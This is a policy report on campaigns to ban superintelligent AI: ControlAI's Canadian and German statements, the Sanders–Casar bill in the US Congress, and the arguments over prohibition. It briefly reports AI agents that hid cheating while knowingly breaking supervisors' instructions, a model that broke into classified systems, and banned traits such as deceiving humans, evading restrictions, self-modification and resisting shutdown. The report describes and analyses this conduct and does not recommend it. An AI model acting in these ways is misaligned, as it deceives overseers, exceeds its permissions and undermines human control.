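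Leahy cited 1987 as a precedent. That year, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear arms treaty, and countries adopted the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The ozone comparison is fairly weak, because chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. A company that gave up superintelligence could still sell ordinary AI, but it would lose the product it expects to be most valuable.

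Alfour thought every country would gain from stopping its own superintelligence projects, even alone, since nobody could control the result. Data centres and AI hacking skills were harder for one country to restrict, because they also have economic or military uses, and he did not want a country to put itself at a disadvantage "while others forge ahead". The bill that ControlAI later wrote for Alex Sobel would come close to such a one-country restriction, by making it a crime in Britain to deliberately improve an AI's hacking skills.

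The MPs were interested but unsure what Canada could achieve. One of them, Hardy, asked whether other countries would take the lead if Canada slowed down. Alfour had 20 seconds to reply and began by saying that any country that built a superintelligence would endanger its own security. This answers the objection only for someone who already believes that superintelligence is uncontrollable, because a government that trusted its own developers to control one would still want to be first. Another MP, Lapointe, found the evidence "very disturbing" and concluded that countries had to act together. Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois called the presentations "quite compelling" before raising the criticism that such warnings are alarmist, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

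The committees also heard from groups with similar concerns. The Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026) lists Anthony Aguirre, the head of FLI, as a witness before the ethics committee on 2 February. The House of Commons also records that a representative of AI Governance and Safety Canada urged MPs in January to prepare an AI treaty that the United States and China might sign "when the crisis hits". The group's founder told the industry committee in March that it had been making recommendations to the government since 2022, so some Canadian MPs had heard warnings about advanced AI long before they met Buteau.

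In April 2026 the Senate of Canada published the evidence that Leahy, by then ControlAI's US director, gave to its transport and communications committee. He warned of systems that "trustworthy, democratically elected institutions" could not control. That phrase might appeal to senators who worry more about powerful companies than about extinction. The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) covered a similar call by a Senate committee witness five days later.

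### What the committees did with it

ControlAI also gave evidence to the Senate's human rights committee, whose chair, Paulette Senior, later appeared among the campaign's supporters. The Senate of Canada's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026) show that Mary Jane McCallum and Kim Pate, who also supported the campaign then or later, were at the committee's meeting on 20 April. The three senators could raise superintelligence, but the Senate had asked the committee to study human rights and economic security, with particular attention to vulnerable groups and the right to work. The summary of its report, the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, therefore begins with jobs, inequality, workplace surveillance and discrimination.

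The industry committee finished its hearings on 16 June and expected to report in the autumn, according to Giuliani, who wrote about the study for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada. Neither Commons inquiry is known to have recommended a ban on superintelligence. Legree (2026) reports in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* that MPs have since become interested in a permanent committee on AI, a proposal with support in several parties. Such a committee would give campaigners a regular place to testify, though it would probably spend much of its time on subjects such as copyright and jobs.

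### The text Canadians signed

ControlAI launched its Canadian statement in June 2026 with the support of 33 politicians. They describe superintelligent AI as able to endanger national security on its own, slip out of human control and "upend international stability", and want protection from its development to be a national security priority. They then make one specific request, that Canada negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit it. (Ronald Reagan used the phrase, a Russian proverb, in arms control talks with the Soviet Union.)

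The Canadian text is blunter than the British one, whose signatories note that experts have called the risk of extinction a global priority. Canadian signatories declare that superintelligent AI is not benign and cite warnings that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". That phrase exaggerates the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which listed AI alongside nuclear war as a priority without claiming that the risks were equally large.

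The Canadian demand would still burden a government less in one respect. British signatories asked for a law that would bind companies in their own country. Canadian signatories asked their government to negotiate a treaty and did not ask for a domestic ban, although Leahy had. Few if any Canadian companies could build a superintelligence soon, so a treaty would mostly restrict foreign ones. A Canadian MP could therefore sign and later oppose a ban at home, on the grounds that a treaty should come first.

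Like Sobel's bill, the statement sets no conditions for lifting the prohibition. Supporters of FLI's conditional ban could sign it, but they would be agreeing to a stricter ban.

### The 33 supporters

ControlAI listed only 13 names in early June. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". The Bloc won 22 seats in the 2025 election, but one of those MPs, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, is listed separately as an independent. ControlAI presumably reached its total of 33 by adding the other 21 to the 12 remaining names, which means nearly two thirds of the supporters came from Champoux's entry.

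| Group | Supporters in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bloc Québécois MPs | 21, through Champoux |
| Conservative MPs | 4: Joël Godin, William Stevenson, Arnold Viersen, Cathay Wagantall |
| Liberal MPs | 3: Steven Guilbeault, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson |
| Independent MP | 1: Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay |
| Senators | 4: Colin Deacon, Tony Loffreda, Mary Jane McCallum, Kim Pate |

The Bloc's support is hard to compare with an individual signature. It is weak evidence of what each of the 21 MPs thinks, and some may never have read the statement. But MPs usually vote with their party, so the caucus's position may predict their votes better than 21 separate signatures would. The Bloc has no prospect of forming a federal government, so it can't carry out the policy itself.

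The other supporters come from varied backgrounds. Guilbeault was a Greenpeace activist before he entered politics, while Viersen and Wagantall are best known for opposing abortion. All three Liberals are former cabinet ministers, and none was in cabinet when ControlAI launched the statement in June. The list has no New Democrats or Greens, although every Green MP elected in Britain in 2024 supports ControlAI's campaign there.

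AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* has a longer list, which adds three senators (Paulette Senior, Judy White and Jim Quinn) but no MPs. It also names Geoffrey Hinton, who signed FLI's statement supporting a prohibition, among the experts who endorse the Canadian statement.

### The Canadian government's position

Ministers have addressed the danger but have not taken up the campaign's demand. In September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing", but when an interviewer asked whether AI was an existential risk, he said only that "we take all the risks seriously". The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that he pointed to the $50 million the government had given Canada's AI Safety Institute. He also announced that Canada and Germany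 would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to design a new kind of AI that is safe from the start.

The prime minister, Mark Carney, came closer to the request for international negotiations by proposing a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That body brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for dangers and agree on standards, which it has no legal power to enforce. A similar technology board might help governments notice that a company was close to superintelligence, but it could not prohibit anything unless they gave it stronger powers.

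None of this was a reply to ControlAI's supporters. Carney made his proposal in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when the heads of several AI companies were also calling for a slower pace. Solomon said that Carney had already discussed the idea with other leaders. Resistance also came from Canadian industry, where Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, complained on the same panel as Solomon that numerical estimates of extinction risk were a "gut vibe check". He also warned against letting a few Silicon Valley companies write the rules. A treaty negotiated by governments would partly address his concern about who writes the rules, but Gomez wanted governments to concentrate on AI as it exists today.

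### One name in Germany

The German campaign was much less developed. In late April 2026, ControlAI's German statement had one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat whose party had joined the governing coalition the year before. The statement was the Canadian text with "Canadians" changed to "Germans", but its final sentence still read "Canada should negotiate" the prohibition. The statement also invited members of the House of Lords to sign.

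ControlAI had evidently not finished preparing the statement, so the single signature is poor evidence of what German politicians think of a ban. Probably few of them had heard the case for one. By June, ControlAI had briefed more than 300 lawmakers across four countries, nearly all of them British, Canadian or American.

The Bundestag has discussed AI safety since then, mainly because of the opposition Greens. They requested a topical debate on regulating AI, held on 25 September. Speakers from several parties thanked them for it, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) reports. Members of different parliamentary groups called for safer AI and less dependence on other countries, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). The Bundestag does not vote in such debates. In October the Greens demanded binding safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous systems,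 according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026).

That demand resembles ControlAI's British statement more than its German one. There is no sign that ControlAI prompted it, and the warnings from AI researchers that September are enough to explain it. ControlAI was, however, becoming better known in Germany, where heise online's *KI-Update Deep-Dive* (2026) devoted an episode in October to why the group wants a ban.

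A separate group, PauseAI Germany, had already made a more detailed proposal. Its *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), which the group entered in the Bundestag's lobby register in January, proposes a ban under international law, with the same two conditions for lifting it as FLI's statement. An international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs, and Germany would argue for the agreement in the EU and the UN.

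The EU matters to the German campaign because its AI Act already sets most of the rules for AI in Germany. Alfour told Canadian MPs in December 2025 that ControlAI had engaged EU lawmakers, but did not describe any resulting proposal. In September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models and on early warning. She also planned to invite the leading AI companies to discuss how to slow development. Governments would need testing and verification to enforce a prohibition, but they could equally use them to manage a continuing race.

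### Did asking for a ban slow recruitment?

Too few German lawmakers have signed to allow a useful comparison, so the best evidence comes from Britain and Canada. The figures below compare each party's number of supporters with the number of seats it won at the last general election.

| | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Binding regulation | Treaty prohibiting superintelligence |
| Age of campaign | 16 months | About 10 months |
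| Staff giving briefings | About 3 | Mainly 1 |
| Governing party's MPs | 25 of 411 (6.1%) | 3 of 169 (1.8%) |
| Conservative MPs | 3 of 121 (2.5%) | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |
| Members of both national chambers | 93 (just over 6%) | 33 of 448 (7.4%) |

Canada's total of 33 supporters looks better than Britain's, since one person won over a slightly higher share of lawmakers in less time. But if the Bloc counts as one supporter, the Canadian total drops to 13, or 2.9%. About ten months into the British campaign, ControlAI probably had between 50 and 70 supporters, or around 20 for each person giving briefings. Canada's total is well above that per-person figure if Bloc members are counted individually, but below it if the Bloc counts as one.

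The same problem affects the success rate. Even if the Canadian staff had briefed every supporter, between 11% and 28% of the lawmakers they met had signed by June, compared with about a third in the first half-year of the British campaign. The lower Canadian rate suggests that the harder demand put some people off, but Canadian lawmakers may also have had less time to decide. British politicians could sign from the start of their campaign, whereas the Canadian statement became public only after about ten months of briefings.

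The clearest difference is between the governing parties. British Labour MPs were three times as likely to sign as Canadian Liberals, probably in part because Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation, whereas Liberals who signed were asking for a policy their government had not adopted. Conservatives, who were in opposition in both countries, signed at almost the same low rate whether ControlAI asked for regulation or a ban.

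## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, five days before Alex Sobel introduced his in London. Sanders is an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats. Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide their cheating, while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The sponsors released the full text on 23 September, and the Senate bill is now S. 5493.

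### Two tests for superintelligence

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. A system would qualify as superintelligence if it outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

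The first test resembles the definition in FLI's launch release and has the same weakness, since it would ban even a highly intelligent but harmless system. The second depends on what a system could do to people, much as Sobel's bill depends on what a system could do to the British state. In a broadcast interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described the target differently, as AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". That description would allow a superintelligence that its owners could reliably switch off, but the first test would ban it.

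The sponsors had started with a lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, proposed to ban any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models of 2026 arguably met that description already. The later definition, a system that beats people at most tasks, leaves more room for current AI, at least in this part of the bill.

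### The ban on precursors

The bill also bans systems that show any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Five of them appear in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and in an article by Del Schlangen for the libertarian magazine Reason:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development;
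- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The sixth may be resistance to shutdown, which the sponsors' earlier summary named as a dangerous capability for the new agency to remove.

A system with any one of these traits would be illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, and the ban on deployment would cover use inside the company that built it. Internal use matters for recursive self-improvement because a company could use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The ban on funding would apply to investors, and the ban on possession would presumably apply to anyone who had downloaded such a model.

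Sobel's draft is less strict about dangerous skills than the American bill. It mostly calls for developers to take precautions, while the bill would ban any system that has such a skill, however its developer trained it.

### The pause and the new department

The bill would stop work on "advanced" AI as soon as it became law. Stan reports that a system would count as advanced if its developer had trained it with at least 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose a systemic risk. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that amount, so the pause would stop any ordinary attempt to train a new frontier model. However, the threshold measures computation rather than ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a future company might build a dangerous system without reaching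 it.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is much smaller than a Cabinet department, in July 2010, but it didn't open until a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. FLI's two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, apply only to lifting a ban on superintelligence, and this bill's ban would be permanent.

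After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, Roll Call reports. The department would monitor systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill combines a ban with a licensing system similar to the one Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, defended in his debate with Dean Ball.

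People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to their summary, companies could also face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company.

### Would it outlaw models already in use?

Schlangen argues that the bill would criminalise current AI because of what future AI might do. His best evidence is the sponsors' statement, in their September press release, that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' own description it would ban systems that the leading laboratories already have.

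A lawyer for one of those laboratories could dispute part of this, because a press release doesn't determine what a statute means, and a model that runs experiments under human direction has arguably not automated the whole process of AI research. But the bill also covers a capacity to "greatly accelerate" that process. Schlangen cites the evaluator METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research. A doubling might well count as great acceleration under the bill.

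The trait of deceiving humans seems even broader, since almost any fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. A court might limit the trait to systems that deceive people on their own initiative, but a company that relied on that reading would be taking a serious risk. Schlangen is therefore right about the wording, and his objection applies to more of the listed traits than the two he connects to the press release.

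Casar, one of the sponsors, told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". He is right about the pause, which has a computing threshold, but a company would still have to worry about the separate ban on precursors.

The sponsors' summary has a better answer, although neither sponsor is known to have given it to Schlangen. The department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that companies could fix a model instead of destroying it. The sponsors may also want the bill to cover some current systems, since they cited those systems' abilities as a reason for it. However, developers can't always remove a dangerous ability and keep the others, because a model that is good at programming will usually know a lot about hacking too.

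Schlangen's complaint about recursive self-improvement is weaker. He notes that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. But the ban on precursors relies instead on the description of automating or accelerating AI research, which is clearer, although "greatly" gives a judge little guidance. A larger problem is that the bill bans systems based on what they can do, regardless of how their owners use them, so a model capable of automating AI research would be illegal even if used only to translate novels.

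He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, a person is usually reckless if they knowingly ignore a substantial and unjustified risk, so an honest accident would not be enough. This standard applies to many serious crimes, including some forms of manslaughter, and Sobel's draft also uses it. It makes sense for AI because a company that built a superintelligence while ignoring clear warnings would be as dangerous as one that built it intentionally.

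A recklessness standard is harsh when combined with such a broad list of traits. Every frontier developer knows that its next model will probably be better at hacking and AI research than the last. An engineer who trained such a model would knowingly risk breaking the law, even if the model was far from superintelligent. Narrowing the list would do more to fix this than requiring proof of intent.

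### Casar's narrower bill

In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he suggested a "skinny bill" on RSI for the next Congress, which he thought might attract Republicans. According to the transcript linked by Reason, he said Congress can't let self-improvement continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation". That sounds like a conditional ban, closer to FLI's statement than to the permanent ban in the September bill.

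When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement without defining it. The omission does little harm there because other words describe the offence. In a bill only about recursive self-improvement, the term would determine which research was legal, so Casar would need to define it. If he copied the existing trait unchanged, his bill, like the September one, would ban models for an ability they may already have.

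Even a narrow ban could stop a lot. AI already helps with research at the leading companies, so a strict version would force them to change their daily work. A mild version might only require people to approve each major step, as Sobel's draft does.

Republicans have so far sponsored milder bills, two of which are in the table with Casar's proposals. Both bills involve the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards.

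| Proposal | Sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and precursors, and pause advanced AI |
| Narrower bill, not yet published | Casar (Democrat) | Restrict recursive self-improvement |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | George Whitesides (Democrat), Pat Harrigan (Republican) | Have NIST track AI self-improvement |
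| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have NIST publish guidelines for using AI agents safely |

The guidelines in the Stop Rogue AI Act would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The monitoring bill is more encouraging for Casar, because it shows that at least one Republican takes self-improvement seriously enough to sponsor a bill about it. Harrigan said that people needed to understand what the change meant "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it", which falls well short of calling for a ban.

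The monitoring bill also grew out of a signature campaign. Rep. Whitesides's office calls the bill a direct response to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories asked for much less than a ban, and the bill soon followed, with a sponsor from each party.

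### Who supported the ban

Sanders and Casar are the only legislators known to have put their names to the ban. Forkast noted that the proposal had no list of cosponsors when they announced it, and reports of the launch three weeks later name no other legislators. Ro Khanna, a prominent California Democrat, spoke about AI on the day they released the text but did not mention a ban. He asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards."

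No Republican legislator is known to have backed the bill, nor is any conservative who signed FLI's 2025 statement. Steve Bannon came closest, since he spoke at the same conference as Sanders on 15 September and shares his opposition to data centres. Don Beyer, a Democrat and possibly the only serving member of Congress to sign the statement, is not known to have backed the bill either.

Not everyone who sympathized with the cause supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of the technology. He said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but wanted a "more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, so he probably objected to this bill rather than to limits in general.

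FLI's statement left enforcement open, so a conservative could sign it without agreeing to a new Cabinet department. Sanders and Casar had to choose an enforcer, and they chose one that suits progressives. Republicans were also unlikely to want to help two of their best-known opponents in the weeks before the midterm elections. The cross-party agreement of October 2025 may have been sincere, but it did not cover how the government should enforce a ban.

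Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti's (2026) Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. They supported a specific law that would pause their own employers' main work, which is a greater commitment than signing a general statement.

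### What ControlAI and FLI contributed

In about nine months, ControlAI briefed more than 90 congressional offices, about one in six. It spoke in person to 18 members, about 3% of the 535 voting members of Congress, and dealt with aides in most of the offices. This is less of a disadvantage than it would be in Westminster, because congressional offices have larger staffs, with policy specialists who draft bills and advise on votes.

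The bill and ControlAI's programme both restrict what they call "precursors", including hacking and automated AI research. Both would also license advanced development and seek an international ban. ControlAI published these ideas before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, so its staff may have influenced the text directly or through other advocates.

There is no direct evidence of that, however. Neither sponsor is known to have been among the 18 members briefed. The definition ControlAI wrote for Sobel also lacks the computing threshold and the test of cognitive performance. ControlAI publicised its part in Sobel's bill and his shutdown amendment, and it would have had good reason to do the same in Washington. It is not known to have claimed any part in the American bill, which suggests that it did not write it.

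FLI has a better documented link to Sanders through an earlier bill. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens its findings with warnings from experts and industry leaders, and cites both FLI's 2023 pause letter and its statement on superintelligence. Sanders's office quoted the pause letter's call for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" in its announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

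Within five months, the statement was cited in a bill's findings. Findings create no legal duties, though, and a senator can cite a letter to support a policy he already wanted. Sanders had his own reasons for opposing the AI companies. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest ones to pay for a public wealth fund, an idea that has little to do with extinction risk. FLI probably gave him useful arguments and respected names to quote. Its September conference can't have prompted his proposed ban, because he spoke there 12 days after announcing it.

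### The White House and the next Congress

The bill Sanders and Casar announced conflicts with a policy the Trump administration had already stated. On 1 and 2 September all G20 members, including Britain, endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI. The bill's proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would be such a regulator. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios hosted the talks. Kratsios said that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem", Forkast reports.

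President Trump was blunter at the UN on 22 September, the day before the sponsors released their text. He opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also said he would start calling AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. If the name catches on, a ban on superintelligence will be harder to explain, since it will sound like a ban on all AI.

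Trump's talk of a race reflects a more serious objection, that China would continue while American companies stopped. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls. But the domestic pause would not wait for a treaty, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed it for that reason. Sanders told Cappelletti that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require cooperation with China, and cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can reach agreement. Unlike the proposed pause, that treaty did not require either side to stop until both had agreed.

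The midterm elections on 3 November did not immediately improve the bill's chances, because the old Congress, which Republicans control, sits until 3 January 2027. Cappelletti had already judged that the bill faced "long odds" in that Congress. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends, and Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it.

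House Democrats already had other AI plans for 2027. Before the elections, Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* reported that the Democrats had a "tremendous appetite" for regulating AI if they won the chamber. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had a draft bill, and a Democratic-led commission was preparing its own proposals. Casar's ban will compete with these for attention, which may be another reason for him to offer a shorter one.

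*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives also want Democrats who may run for president in 2028 to adopt the ban, and Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". That September, two possible candidates, Governors Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, announced a plan to regulate AI and an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, respectively. Neither is known to have endorsed the ban. Until January 2029, any version that Congress passed would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which the Democrats could not reach without Republican votes.

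## The dispute over whether a prohibition is the right demand

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence think a ban is the wrong demand. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a milder statement, Pacing the Frontier, in July 2026, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of their own that November. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reproduces the comments that employees left with their signatures, which include many of the arguments on both sides.

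### The campaigners' case

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people. He says developers barely understand the models they already have. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has estimated that they understand about 3% of what happens inside those models. Even if a scientist found a method of control, Miotti argues, a rival company or country could rush ahead without it. He therefore sees an international prohibition as the only solution.

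Miotti also thinks governments are reacting to the wrong danger. The head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Anthropic's model Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The Trump administration then set up voluntary tests of new models and barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's. Such measures make sense for a weapon that the wrong person might use, but they do much less about a system that pursues its own objectives.

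Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, makes a similar distinction in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, noting that a nuclear weapon can't improve itself or resist being switched off. He recalls that before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead because they found it extraordinarily unlikely. AI scientists offer no such reassurance. The lack of reassurance is a good argument for making developers prove their systems safe, but it is weaker evidence that superintelligence can't be controlled, since a risk nobody has calculated could be large or small.

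The rest of the case is political. Miotti writes that most policymakers have heard only from AI executives promising enormous profits, which fits what ControlAI's staff found in Westminster. A politician who is worried may also keep quiet for fear of being alone, and signatures help with that. Mowshowitz, the blogger who signed FLI's 2025 statement, thought it important to create common knowledge, meaning that people know others share their view and that those others know it too.

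Campaigners also prefer a simple demand because companies can weaken a complicated one. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), Miotti and a colleague, Tolga Bilge, cite OpenAI's voluntary safety rules as an example. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in those rules. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings.

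But politicians can weaken a ban too. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, has described the organization's proposed prohibition as a system of safety standards.

### Verification and China

Lord Markham told the House of Lords in January that a moratorium might let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* similarly argues that if superintelligence is outlawed, "only outlaws will develop it". The article recommends building a good superintelligence to neutralise bad ones, but this assumes somebody can make a good one, which the campaigners deny.

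Miotti replies that superintelligence would be hard to build in secret. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists recently used free satellite images to track the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

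Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI. He acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that compliance would be hard to verify, partly because benign and dangerous work can look alike. Satellites can locate a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing, so inspectors would probably need access to the buildings or the chips.

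Miotti also concedes that the opportunity may not last, because within a few years better algorithms and more efficient chips could allow someone to build superintelligence with so few resources that nobody would notice. This is a reason to act quickly, as Miotti argues, but it also means that a treaty based on counting chips would become less effective over time unless governments also restricted research, as Scher proposes.

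Rivalry with China could prevent a treaty from being signed even if it were easy to verify. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed Pacing the Frontier but commented that the United States should keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. Miotti and Browne both answer that no country has an interest in a technology that would overpower its own government. That argument should persuade any government that believes superintelligence is uncontrollable. President Trump evidently does not believe this, since he told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

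Miotti admits that Washington has little interest in cooperating, but points out that people once said the same about nuclear weapons and no country has used one in war since 1945. Nuclear treaties have slowed the spread of these weapons but haven't stopped it, and nine countries now have them. A superintelligence treaty that worked only that well would fail, since the campaigners themselves say a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone.

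Supporters of a ban therefore need stronger enforcement than nuclear treaties have. Miotti suggests sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run MIRI's campaign for a treaty, write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* (If Anyone Builds It) that governments must make evasion difficult and costly. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that countries should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre. The milder measures may not be enough, because a government that expects superintelligence to bring it world dominance might well accept sanctions.

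### The cost of waiting

About 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence that people could control might save many of them. Nick Bostrom, one of the first philosophers to warn about superintelligence, considers these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), focusing mainly on the interests of people alive today. In one example, people have an average of 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would let them live for 1,400, roughly what they could expect if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it would then lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone was above about 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal illness.

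This calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it counts most against permanent bans like the ones Alex Sobel and Bernie Sanders proposed, and much less against waiting. Slightly under 1% of the world's population dies each year, so with a 50% chance of catastrophe, a year's delay would be worthwhile on the same assumptions if it cut that chance by only about 0.4 percentage points. Bostrom favours some delay in many cases, but late in the process, when researchers have a very capable system to study and have not yet fully deployed it. FLI's ban on development would rule out this kind of delay.

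The result also depends on whose lives count, which no evidence could settle. Bostrom argued in 2003 that someone who cares equally about everybody who might ever live should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

Campaigners answer that a ban would leave most useful AI alone. Those who signed ControlAI's British statement praised specialised AI for its contribution to science and public services, and under a ban companies could keep using it to look for medicines. How far specialised AI could replace a superintelligence is a factual question, but nobody can measure the benefits of a system that doesn't exist. Some people inside the industry want to limit in advance how long any delay could last. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed Pacing the Frontier and promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever", as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier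 Lab Employee Open Letter*.

### Attention to present harms

When FLI published its pause letter in 2023, the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored real ones, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass copying of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems. They also thought talk of all-powerful machines helped the companies by making their products sound more impressive.

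Part of this objection can be tested. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed some participants news about existential risks from AI. They became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence that extinction warnings don't distract the public from present harms. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time for debates and bills.

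FLI has since campaigned on jobs and children as well as superintelligence. This suggests that one organisation can work on all three, though FLI has far more money than most of its critics.

### The disagreement among safety advocates

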